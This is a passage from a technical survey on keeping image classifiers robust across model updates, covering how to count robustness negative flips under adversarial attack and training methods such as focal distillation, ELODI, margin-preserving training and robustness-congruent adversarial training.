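Chance alone can produce false flips, because many attacks start from a random point. If an attack succeeds half the time on a certain image, and we run it twice on the same model as though the model had been updated in between, there is a 25% chance that the first attack fails and the second succeeds. With five independent restarts in each round, the chance falls to about 3%. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), running PGD from three random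 starts per image raised its success rate on all four datasets tested. The restarts did not change the outcome of the paper's comparison between two kinds of network, but chance failures of an attack distort a count of individual flips more than a comparison of averages.

A simple control is to attack the old model again with a different random seed and count the flips between the two runs. The RNF rate of the real update should clearly exceed this noise baseline. The zeros on the diagonal of the table are not such a control, since a model compared with itself cannot regress. For language models, *No Universal Signal* cites a similar argument by Cacioli (2026), who prefers repeated sampling to flip counts from a single run.

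A systematic weakness in the attack is harder to notice, and a slightly weak attack can overcount flips. Suppose that 5% of images truly lose their robustness in an update, that another 35% are vulnerable under both models, and that the attack finds 95% of the vulnerable images for each model, with its misses independent between the two. It then detects true losses on 4.75% of images. On a further 1.66% (0.05 × 0.95 × 35%), it fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, which produces false flips. The measured rate is therefore 6.4% instead of 5%. Some images are probably hard to attack on both models, which would reduce the number of false flips. A very weak attack undercounts flips because it finds hardly any vulnerable images for either model.

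The 95% figure is realistic for C3 and C5. Croce and Hein ran AutoPGD with the DLR loss on four of the seven models, first untargeted and then targeted. The untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while the targeted attack tries to reach each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted attack lowered measured robust accuracy by 3.33 points for C1, 2.29 for C3, 2.02 for C5 and 1.10 for C7. For C3 and C5, the untargeted attack found about 95% as many failures as AutoAttack did.

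Angioni and colleagues name only the DLR loss, which suggests they used the untargeted form, and they use half as many steps as Croce and Hein. If they did use the untargeted form, their flip rates include some errors of this kind. These errors could distort a rate most when the attack misses many of the old model's weaknesses and the reported rate is low. For example, replacing C1 with C7 gives an RNF rate of 3.25%, about the size of the shortfall for C1. The images the attack missed on C1 could account for much of that rate, but only if C7 fails on them too.

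The software can matter even more than the form of the attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmark 102 attacks on nine networks, each with the same limit on computation. They score each attack by how closely it matches the best result from any of the attacks across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, AutoPGD scored 90.9% in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Angioni and colleagues used AdvLib, but a company that tested its old model with one library and its new model with the other could easily mistake the change of software for a gain or loss of robustness.

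Angioni and colleagues estimated the error that comes from the choice of test images. They resampled the test set 1,000 times with replacement (the bootstrap method) and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for the RNF rate and 1 point for robust error. This estimate excludes errors from the attack, which persist in every resample. Even a standard deviation of 0.5 points matters when a training method lowers the RNF rate by only a few tenths of a point, as in some of the fine-tuning results.

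### Stronger attacks and certificates

AutoAttack reduces the risk of missing an adversarial example by combining different kinds of attack. It runs AutoPGD with cross-entropy, targeted AutoPGD with the DLR loss, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models from published papers. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

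Using a variety of attacks is especially valuable for counting flips. Croce and Hein point out that two attacks can give a model similar robust accuracy while succeeding on different inputs. Either attack would then be adequate for measuring average robustness, but using one on the old model and the other on the new would produce flips even if the models were identical. Taking the worst result of several attacks on each model makes these false flips less likely.

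AutoAttack remains the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, but it can miss weaknesses too. *RobustBench* (2020) describes how the leaderboard flags models whose robustness AutoAttack may overestimate and which may need an attack adapted to their defence. The leaderboard also reports the worst result from AutoAttack and any other evaluation.

Targeted attacks account for much of AutoAttack's running time. In their 2026 conference paper *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed both forms of AutoPGD on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The untargeted attack took 276 seconds and left 68.23% robust accuracy, while the targeted one took 1,938 seconds and left 67.29%. Their improved untargeted version starts with cross-entropy, briefly pushes each image away from an unlikely class, and then continues with the DLR loss.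 It reached 67.44% in 275 seconds. A developer who has to test every new version could therefore get most of the targeted attack's extra strength in about a seventh of the time.

All of these tests use a fixed budget, and an input that flips at one budget may not flip at another. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change, like FAB, removes the need to choose a budget. If the smallest change it finds for an image is 10/255 for the old model and 6/255 for the new one, the image is a robustness negative flip at every budget from 6/255 up to just below 10/255, where only the new model is fooled. With one such measurement per image and model, we can plot the RNF rate against the budget.

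Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that average robust accuracy hides the inputs that are easiest to attack. They mislabel a few training examples close to the decision boundary, train the model, and test whether a small change to each example makes the model return to the true label. With standard adversarial training and 1% of the examples mislabelled, these changes succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled examples the model had learned, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded 36.82% of the time. A high rate is unsurprising for examples chosen to be fragile and given false labels, and the method requires retraining the model. It does not count flips between versions, but one could apply the same audit to each version.

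A certificate, the kind of proof that a verifier looks for, can establish that a model is robust on an input, which a failed attack cannot. Certificates therefore give lower and upper bounds on the RNF rate. The lower bound counts inputs that have a certificate under the old model and a successful attack against the new one, which are definitely flips. The upper bound counts every input on which attacks failed against the old model and no certificate exists for the new one.

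The range is wider when more inputs remain undecided. For one MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack failed on 93.96% of the images, and verification had already shown that at least 93.32% were robust, so only 0.64% were undecided. They noted in 2020 that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, where the undecided share would be much greater. A lost certificate also does not prove a loss of robustness. Some of the images without a proof in Le and Cao's comparison of training seeds may still be safe.

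## Training a new model to keep the old model's correct answers

Methods for preventing robustness negative flips build on earlier methods for clean (unaltered) inputs. Most of the earlier methods add a term to the training loss that ties the new model's outputs to those of another model. Xie and colleagues instead started with a cap on the negative flip rate and then relaxed it into a distillation term, as Zhang (2026) describes in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. All the results below are for clean inputs.

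### Reweighting and focal distillation

Yan and colleagues first tried doubling the weight in the cross-entropy loss of training examples that the old model classified correctly. When they trained ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet, this lowered the NF rate only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, it raised the NF rate from 7.77% to 11.07% and the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47%.

They found it hard to choose a weight that was large enough to matter but did not make the network memorise the examples. The reweighted loss also contains only one yes-or-no fact about the old model per example, since the correct label was already the training target.

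Focal distillation, the main form of positive-congruent training (PCT), uses the old model's outputs as well. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(y_i, f(x_i)) + \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x_i) = y_i]\big)\, D\big(f(x_i), f^{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two models' outputs on the same training example. Yan and colleagues tried two distances:

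$$D_{\text{LM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x) - f^{\text{old}}(x)\|_2^2, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(f(x)/\tau),\ \sigma(f^{\text{old}}(x)/\tau)\big).$$

$D_{\text{LM}}$, or logit matching, is half the sum of squared differences between logits. $D_{\text{KL}}$ uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$, then applies the softmax $\sigma$ to turn them into probabilities.

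A high temperature flattens the probabilities. At $\tau = 100$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% instead of the earlier 67%, 24% and 9%. When two distributions are this flat, the KL divergence between them is roughly proportional to the squared differences between the logits, after subtracting each model's average logit. Yan and colleagues found that the KL version lowers the NF rate effectively only at high temperatures such as 100, where it is close to logit matching.

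The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the new model imitates the old one on every example, and $\beta$ adds weight on the examples the old model classified correctly. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 retraining with logit matching. The old model's error rate was 30.24%.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | New model's error | NF rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
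| 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ignores the old model's mistakes but helps little. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples to avoid flips. Even when the old model misclassifies a photograph, its logits show how it ranks the classes. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary distillation, which lowers the NF rate to 3.90%.

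At $\beta = 20$, the method produces more errors and more negative flips than no treatment. The very large loss term probably disrupted the optimisation. Excessive imitation of the old model can't explain the result, because an exact copy would have no negative flips.

The best setting, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, removes almost two thirds of the negative flips and adds only 0.18 points to the error rate. But the new model also corrects fewer of the old model's mistakes. The error rates imply that positive flips fell from 6.39% to 2.12%, so the new model's predictions are much closer to the old model's. This hardly matters when the two models are equally accurate.

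Losing positive flips matters more when the update is a real improvement. For an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation with the KL distance lowered the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.90%, but raised the new model's error from 25.85% to 26.32%. These figures imply that positive flips fell from 9.28% to 6.82%, a loss of 2.46 points, which is more than the 1.99-point reduction in negative flips. An operator who mainly wants to avoid new mistakes might still accept this trade.

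Yan and colleagues report no tests of positive-congruent training (PCT) under adversarial attack. Angioni and colleagues later applied PCT to robust image classifiers, and researchers have also applied it to malware detectors.

### Why ensembles flip less

An ensemble averages the logits of several separately trained networks. Yan and colleagues trained two ensembles of 16 ResNet-18 networks each and treated one as an update of the other. The NF rate was 1.70%, although the only link between the ensembles was their training data. Some of the reduction comes from better accuracy, since each ensemble had an error rate of about 26%. But the relative NF rate was also low, at 0.09, compared with 0.11 for focal distillation and 0.30 for untreated single networks.

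Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explain this through the randomness of training. For a given image, the logits vary from one training run to another around some mean $\mu$, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that describes their scatter. Averaging $m$ networks leaves the mean alone but divides the covariance by $m$. The difference between an old and a new ensemble's logits is then approximately

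$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}},\ \frac{\Sigma_{\text{old}} + \Sigma_{\text{new}}}{m}\right).$$

If both ensembles use the same architecture, the means are equal and the difference shrinks towards zero as the ensembles grow. With different architectures, the means can differ, so some flips remain however large the ensembles are. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, drew random ensembles from them, and found that the size of the logit differences on individual images matched this formula well.

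A simplified case with two classes shows which flips disappear. Suppose the correct class's lead over the wrong one has a standard deviation of 1 across training runs. The table gives the chance that a model classifies the image correctly and the chance of a negative flip between two independently trained models.

| Average lead | One network: correct | One network: negative flip | Ensemble of 16: correct | Ensemble of 16: negative flip |
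|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 13.3% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| −1 | 16% | 13.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 24.8% | 66% | 22.6% |

On an equal mix of the first two kinds of image, accuracy is 50% with or without ensembles, but the ensembles have almost no flips because their answers, including the wrong ones, are repeatable. Images with an average lead near zero still flip often. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a two-class experiment, where ensembles mainly prevented flips on images far from the decision boundary whose logits differed widely between single networks.

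This explanation assumes that the training data stay the same. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) tested what happens when the data change. They trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, drawing a new random sample of the training data each time, and counted every change in the predicted class. Two single networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Ensembles whose members all shared one sample did not reliably reduce this disagreement, because averaging over random seeds does not remove the variation between samples. Training each of five networks on its own sample, a technique called bagging, cut the disagreements by 40% to 54% on every dataset. An operator who expects to retrain on new data therefore has reason to vary the data within the ensemble too.

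The main drawback is that an ensemble has to run all its networks on every input. The 16-network ensemble has 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for one ResNet-18. Yan and colleagues do not test their ensembles against attacks, and neither do Zhao and colleagues in their main experiments. The argument about averaging applies to a fixed input, but an attacker can search $B(x)$ for the point where the ensemble does worst.

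### Distilling an ensemble into one model

ELODI (Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition) aims to get the stability of an ensemble from a single network. For each version of a classifier, Zhao and colleagues train eight networks of the architecture they want to deploy, each with a different random seed. They then train one more network, the student, on cross-entropy loss plus the squared differences between its logits and the ensemble's average logits. They deploy the student and discard the ensemble.

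By default, the added term covers only the ten classes with the highest logits. When two networks disagreed on an image, one network's wrong answer usually also ranked high in the other, so these classes are the most likely to swap ranks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, matching only these ten logits gave a slightly lower negative flip rate (2.11%) than matching all of them (2.18%).

For the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ELODI lowered the NF rate from 4.30% to 2.11%, close to the 1.95% between full ensembles. The new model's error also fell, from 24.66% to 23.10%. Positive flips (old errors that the new model corrects), calculated from the error rates, stayed at about 10%, whereas focal distillation reduced them. One reason is that ELODI's teacher, an ensemble of models with the new architecture, is more accurate than the old model.

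ELODI trains the new model without using the old one. It reduces negative flips because each version is close to the average model of its own architecture, which also makes the method convenient for a series of updates. Across ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the negative flip rates between pairs of versions were between 2.04% and 2.25%, down from as much as 4.41%. The benefit is smaller if the operator has already deployed an old model trained in the ordinary way. Zhao and colleagues then add a second loss term that matches the new model's logits to the old model's, which recovers some of the difference.

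Training takes much more computation because it requires eight additional networks and their outputs throughout the student's training. The main experiments include no attacks. An ensemble of ordinary networks would be a poor teacher of robustness, so a robust version would presumably need adversarial training for the ensemble as well, which would multiply the computation further.

### Preserving margins when classes are added

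Distilling the old model helps less when an update adds classes, because the old model has no outputs for them. Yan and colleagues trained an old model on half of ImageNet's classes and a new one on all of them. On images of the original classes, focal distillation lowered the negative flip rate only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

Ricci and colleagues attribute these flips to shrinking margins, where an image's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the largest other logit. Margins shrink because adding classes to the same space puts each one closer to its neighbours, and because a new class can resemble an old one. In their CIFAR-10 example, adding "dog" interferes with "cat".

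Their method, Margin Preserving Training (MPT), adds a constant $k$ to the logits of all the new classes during training. The loss for an image of class $y$ becomes

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y + \Delta_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + \Delta_i}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for an old class,} \\ k & \text{for a new class,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. Ricci and colleagues use $k = 4$ on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and 1.5 on ImageNet.

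Suppose there is one old class and one new class, and an image of the old class has a margin of 2. The ordinary loss is 0.13, so further training can reduce it only slightly. With $k = 4$ the loss is 2.13, and the margin has to reach 6 before the loss falls to 0.13. The deployed model doesn't use $k$, so the old class keeps the larger margin.

This reduces accuracy on the new class. An image of that class with a margin of −2, which the deployed model will misclassify, has a loss of only 0.13. To restore accuracy, Ricci and colleagues apply focal distillation from two teachers: the old model and a new model that they train on all the classes with the ordinary loss.

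One study tested MPT on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, updating from a 50-class model to a 100-class one. The study's ELODI results come from its own implementation, which also distils the old model.

| Method | Error on old classes | Error on all classes | NF rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 33.27% | – | – |
| No treatment | 40.40% | 39.12% | 14.04% |
| Focal distillation (KL) | 39.44% | 38.79% | 11.94% |
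| ELODI | 37.98% | 38.45% | 10.56% |
| MPT (KL) | 34.32% | 38.55% | 9.26% |

MPT has the fewest negative flips, and its overall error is almost the same as ELODI's. It needs only one extra network, compared with eight for ELODI. But when the new model was a ResNet-50, MPT with logit matching had a negative flip rate of 9.42%, slightly worse than ELODI's 9.10%. The KL version of MPT reached 8.62%.

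In ImageNet experiments with ResNet-18, the untreated NF rate was about 9.2% and the overall error was 32.88%. The constant alone lowered the NF rate to 7.71% but raised the error to 34.13%. Adding KL distillation lowered them to 6.09% and 32.76%. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the second teacher, because the results for distillation without the constant are identical to those for ordinary focal distillation, which has only the old model as a teacher.

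NF rates are safe to compare only within a paper, because papers can report different rates for the same kind of update. For an update from ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet's classes to ResNet-50 trained on all of them, Zhao and colleagues report an NF rate of 14.07% without any method to reduce it, and Ricci and colleagues report 6.14%.

Ricci and colleagues report no tests under attack. Their method preserves gaps between logits, which can grow even as the distance to the decision boundary shrinks, as in the earlier linear example. Preserving these gaps therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, though the method's name may suggest it.

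### Interpolating weights

A developer can also reduce flips after training, by mixing the old and new models' parameters. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, compute

$$\theta = t\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1 - t)\,\theta_{\text{new}},$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. A larger $t$ brings the model closer to the old one, which means fewer negative flips but eventually lower accuracy. The developer can try many values of $t$ without retraining, and the result is a single model that costs no more to run.

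The two models need the same architecture, and the new one should start from the old one's parameters. Schumann and colleagues mapped the loss between pairs of text classifiers. A model fine-tuned from the old one stayed in the same low-loss region, so the points between the two models also worked well. A model trained again from the original pretrained network was three times as far from the old one, and the path between them crossed a region of high loss.

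On requests to a virtual assistant, that second kind of retraining gave 83.4% accuracy and a 3.3% NF rate. Fine-tuning the old model instead reduced the NF rate to 2.8%, and interpolation reduced it to 1.4% with the same 83.4% accuracy. Replacing $\theta_{\text{new}}$ with the average of 16 new models' parameters reduced the rate further, to 0.7%. But when the update added a fourth topic to a news classifier, interpolation gave a 3.6% NF rate, compared with 3.5% for plain retraining.

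The main experiments include no attacks. Even if both original models are robust, a model interpolated between them can have low loss on clean inputs and high loss on adversarial examples, so testing its robustness requires attacking it directly.

### Choosing between old and new outputs

If the operator keeps the old model running, the system can fall back on it for individual inputs. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, train a small network, the gate, that reads the new model's internal features and returns a weight $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The combined logits are

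$$(1 - g(x))\,\frac{f^{\text{old}}(x)}{T} + g(x)\,f^{\text{new}}(x),$$

where $T$ rescales the old model's logits. They train the new model alone at first, because otherwise the gate quickly learns to favour the old model, which is already fully trained.

Lai and colleagues updated the language model BERT-base to the larger BERT-large on a task that asks whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. Combining the old and new models' logits through a gate reduced the NF rate from 2.72% to 0.73%, with almost the same accuracy. An equal average of the two models' logits, with no gate, reached 1.04%, while an ensemble of five new models reached only 1.98%, so the old model's outputs are evidently very useful. The method requires running both models, although Lai and colleagues also propose storing the old model's outputs and using those of the most similar stored input.

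In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) consider a large unlabelled collection, such as a user's photographs, with a stored prediction for each item. They use each model's known error rates to estimate the probability of every possible label for an item, and change the stored label only if the new one is sufficiently more probable. They assume that the models' errors are independent given the true label, but acknowledge that this is probably not quite true.

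In a simulation of 16 successive updates on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, always adopting the latest prediction caused 24,214 negative flips in total and ended at 79.2% accuracy. Replacing the stored label only when the new one was ten times as probable cut the flips to 2,112 but lowered final accuracy to 77.0%.

All these schemes depend on recognising when the new model is likely to be wrong. Yan and colleagues found that images with negative flips tend to have high uncertainty, but not distinctly enough to tell them apart from other images. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* similarly finds that the best warning sign for language models depends on the task. Its system for returning risky questions to the old model is only a proof of concept.

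Neither Lai and colleagues nor Träuble and colleagues reports attacks on inputs in their main experiments. The "adversarial" sequence that Träuble and colleagues test is a series of models that arrive in order of decreasing accuracy. Keeping a robust old model available does not make the combined system robust on the same inputs. An attacker can choose a perturbation that shifts the gate towards the new model and makes the new model wrong, even if the old model would still classify the altered input correctly.

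## Robustness-congruent adversarial training

The methods above compare the old and new models on unaltered inputs, but robustness failures occur on altered ones, and the most damaging alteration differs between models. Angioni and colleagues therefore apply distillation to adversarial examples, which they regenerate throughout training. Their baseline, positive-congruent adversarial training (PCAT), is a direct extension of PCT. Their main proposal, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), adds a third model.

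### PCAT

PCAT minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'_i\in B(x_i)}\Big[L(y_i,f(x'_i))+\lambda\big(\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x'_i)=y_i]\big)\,D\big(f(x'_i),f^{\text{old}}(x'_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is focal distillation with logit matching as the distance $D$, except that it replaces each clean input with an adversarial example $x'_i$ and applies an overall weight $\lambda$ to the distillation term.

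Angioni and colleagues see two problems with PCAT. It is hard to tune, partly because the weights can take any non-negative value and $\lambda$ is redundant (doubling it is the same as doubling both $\alpha$ and $\beta$). The second problem is that larger weights increase the whole loss, and therefore the size of the training steps.

PCAT also makes poor use of an existing model that is better than the old one. A developer can start training from that model, as Angioni and colleagues do in their experiments, but no term in the loss preserves its strengths. The $\alpha$ term pulls the new model towards the old one on every adversarial example, including those that fool the old model.

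Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The new model classifies $x'$ correctly with logits (2, 1, 0), and the old model misclassifies it with logits (0, 1.5, 0). With $\lambda = \alpha = 1$, the PCAT loss is 0.408 for classification plus 2.125 for the distance, or 2.533. If the new model had exactly the old model's logits, the distance would be zero and the total loss would be 1.869, so the loss is lower when the new model copies the old model's mistake.

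### The RCAT objective

The old model $f^{\text{old}}$ is the one now in use. The source model $f^{\text{src}}$ is a more accurate and more robust model that someone has already trained, such as a published classifier. The new model $f$ starts as a copy of the source model, and training adjusts it to reduce flips. RCAT minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'_i\in B(x_i)}\Big[\gamma L(y_i,f(x'_i))+\alpha D\big(f(x'_i),f^{\text{src}}(x'_i)\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x'_i)=y_i]\,D\big(f(x'_i),f^{\text{old}}(x'_i)\big)\Big],$$

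with all three weights between 0 and 1 and $\alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$.

The $\gamma$ term is ordinary adversarial training. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new model close to the source model on every adversarial example. This helps preserve the source model's robustness, which developers usually achieve with elaborate recipes that need a lot of computation, and which a short round of simpler fine-tuning could partly undo. The $\beta$ term keeps the new model close to the old one, but only where the old model classifies $x'$ correctly. Because the weights sum to 1, the developer only has to choose two of them.

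Angioni and colleagues tried $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.1$, among other settings. In an example with these values, the first class is again correct, and the logits at $x'$ are (2, 1, 0) for the new model, (2.5, 0.5, 0) for the source and (1.5, 0, 0) for the old model.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.1 × 0.408 | 0.041 |
| Distance to the source model | 0.5 × ½(0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.125 |
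| Distance to the old model | 0.4 × ½(0.5² + 1²) | 0.250 |

The loss is about 0.416. If $x'$ had fooled the old model, the last term would disappear and the loss would be about 0.166, whatever the old model's logits were. Copying the old model's mistake no longer lowers the loss. If the new model's logits were (0, 1.5, 0), the loss would be about 2.0, mostly because those logits are so far from the source model's.

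When the old model is right, the two distance terms together are smallest at a weighted average of the two models' logits,

$$\frac{\alpha f^{\text{src}}(x')+\beta f^{\text{old}}(x')}{\alpha+\beta},$$

which is about (2.06, 0.28, 0) in the example. RCAT therefore trains a single network towards a blend of two, somewhat like the average that Lai and colleagues computed by running both models. If both models classify $x'$ correctly, the blend does too.

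The harder case is an $x'$ that fools the source model but not the old one, since this is how a naive update loses robustness. Suppose the first class is correct, the source logits are (1, 2, 0) and the old logits are (1.5, 0, 0). With the weights above, the blend is (1.22, 1.11, 0), which narrowly favours the correct class. With $\alpha=0.75$ and $\beta=0.2$, another setting that Angioni and colleagues tried, the blend is (1.11, 1.58, 0), which favours the wrong class, and the remaining weight of 0.05 on the classification loss is too small to change that. So whether RCAT pushes towards repairing a flip depends on how badly $x'$ fools the source model, how strongly the old model favours the correct class, and the ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$.

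Logit matching also penalises harmless differences. Adding 1 to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but increases its distance from the other models. If the old and source models produce logits on different scales, part of the $\beta$ term's effect is to match the scale.

### The algorithm

The RCAT algorithm has six lines:

1. Copy the source model's parameters into the new model, $f_w$, where $w$ stands for its parameters.
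2. Repeat lines 3 to 5 for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data).
3. Take each training example $(x, y)$ in turn.
4. Attack the example to find an $x^\star$ in $B(x)$ at which the loss is as high as possible.
5. Compute the gradient of the RCAT loss at $x^\star$ with respect to $w$, and change $w$ by a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Return the new model.

In practice, lines 3 to 5 process a batch of examples at once. On CIFAR-10, Angioni and colleagues train for 12 epochs on 40,000 images in batches of 500, so the whole update takes 960 steps.

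After line 1, the new model is identical to the source model, so the $\alpha$ term and its gradient are zero until it moves away from the source. The first step therefore depends only on the classification loss and the pull towards the old model.

For line 4, Angioni and colleagues use the attack from fast adversarial training, which shifts $x$ by a random amount within the budget and then takes one FGSM step.

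### Danskin's theorem

Line 5 treats $x^\star$ as fixed, although a change in the parameters can also change which altered input is worst. The justification is Danskin's theorem. Let $g(w, x')$ be the loss at $x'$ and $\phi(w)=\max_{x'\in B(x)} g(w,x')$ the worst-case loss. The theorem requires $g$ to be differentiable in $w$, with a gradient that varies continuously with both $w$ and $x'$. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the parameters move in a direction $h$ is

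$$\phi'(w;h)=\max_{x^\star} h^\top\nabla_w g(w,x^\star),$$

where the maximum is over all the inputs $x^\star$ that attain the worst-case loss. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is simply the gradient of $g$ at that input, and line 5 is correct.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, even if several inputs tie for the worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss $\phi$, provided the gradient isn't zero. Latorre and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises $\phi$ and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it, but $\phi$ can rise in both directions where it has a kink.

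The problem can arise with only two parameters. Suppose two adversarial examples have equal, linear losses with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.1, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second parameter would reduce both losses.

As a remedy, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, which finds several adversarial examples for each input and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the combining step as a search for the best non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the two-parameter case, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give a combined gradient of (0, 1), so the update lowers only the second parameter. On CIFAR-10, the method increased robustness faster than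 PGD training early on. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are both very common, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

A real attack may not find any of the worst inputs. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) covers a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses, which still needs at least one true maximiser. It shows that the gradient at a point that is not a maximiser can be zero, which stalls training. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the training step at least helps against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but notes that adversarial training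 works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

RCAT also departs from the theorem's conditions because the $\beta$ term switches off abruptly where $x'$ crosses the old model's decision boundary, so the gradient with respect to $w$ jumps as $x'$ varies. Angioni and colleagues apply the theorem without discussing this jump. They cite the empirical success of approximate attacks in ordinary adversarial training, but whether that success carries over to RCAT needs to be tested experimentally.

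### What the attack maximises

The paper doesn't make clear which loss the attack in line 4 is meant to increase. In the 2024 version by Angioni and colleagues, the algorithm uses the symbol for the whole RCAT loss, but the passage on Danskin's theorem defines $x^\star$ with the symbol for the classification loss alone. Standard FGSM also increases the classification loss. The published paper links to the library used for the test attacks but not to an implementation of RCAT, which would show which loss was used.

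The two choices can lead to different training examples. Suppose training has just begun, so the $\alpha$ term is zero, and the old model's logits are (1.5, 0, 0) at two candidate points in $B(x)$. The weights are the same as in the worked example.

| New model's logits | Prediction | Classification loss | Whole RCAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1, 0) | wrong | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| (5, 0, 0) | right | 0.01 | 2.45 |

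An attack on the classification loss selects the first point, where the new model makes a mistake, while an attack on the whole loss selects the second, where the new model is right but more confident than the old one. Training on the second point would make the model less confident without removing a vulnerability. The advantage of attacking the whole loss is that the $\beta$ term, which can only add to the loss, steers the attack toward points that the old model classifies correctly, where robustness can be lost.

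If the attack uses the classification loss instead, line 4 finds an input where that loss is high, but line 5 lowers a different function. The method can still work, but it no longer solves the min-max problem in the RCAT objective, and Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the step in line 5.

### Where the old model counts as robust

A robustness negative flip requires the old model to resist every attack in $B(x)$. The indicator in the $\beta$ term checks the old model at only one point, which comes from an attack on the new model. In their theoretical analysis, Angioni and colleagues use a stricter condition than the loss does, defining the relevant training examples as those that the old model classifies correctly everywhere in $B(x)$.

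Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest how much the looser check could matter. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and method but different initial weights, and made FGSM examples against one of them. The other network classified 67.0% of these examples correctly. A direct 20-step PGD attack on a network of this kind reduced accuracy to 45.8%. If the old model behaved like this, at least 21% of the images would pass the indicator's check even though a direct attack succeeds, and these would be almost a third of the images that pass.

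Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer particularly well between such similar networks, so the gap could be larger when an update changes the architecture. But RCAT makes the new model more like the old one, which could make attacks transfer better and narrow the gap.

The indicator can err only by including too many images. If the old model is robust on an image, it is right at every point in $B(x)$, so the indicator is always on. The $\beta$ term therefore covers every training image on which robustness could be lost, but also some on which the old model was never robust. On those images, the old model is still right at $x'$, so imitating it there may do no harm. But imitating it cannot prevent a robustness negative flip on those images, and may pull the new model away from a source model that is more robust on them.

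A developer could make the check stricter by attacking the old model once on each training image before training, then keeping the $\beta$ term only for images on which the attack failed. A ten-step PGD attack on 40,000 images takes 400,000 gradient computations. The 12 epochs of RCAT take at least 960,000, since each image in each epoch needs at least one for the attack and one for the training step. If the networks are of similar size, the stricter check would add at most about 40% to the compute spent on gradients. Angioni and colleagues do not test this variant.

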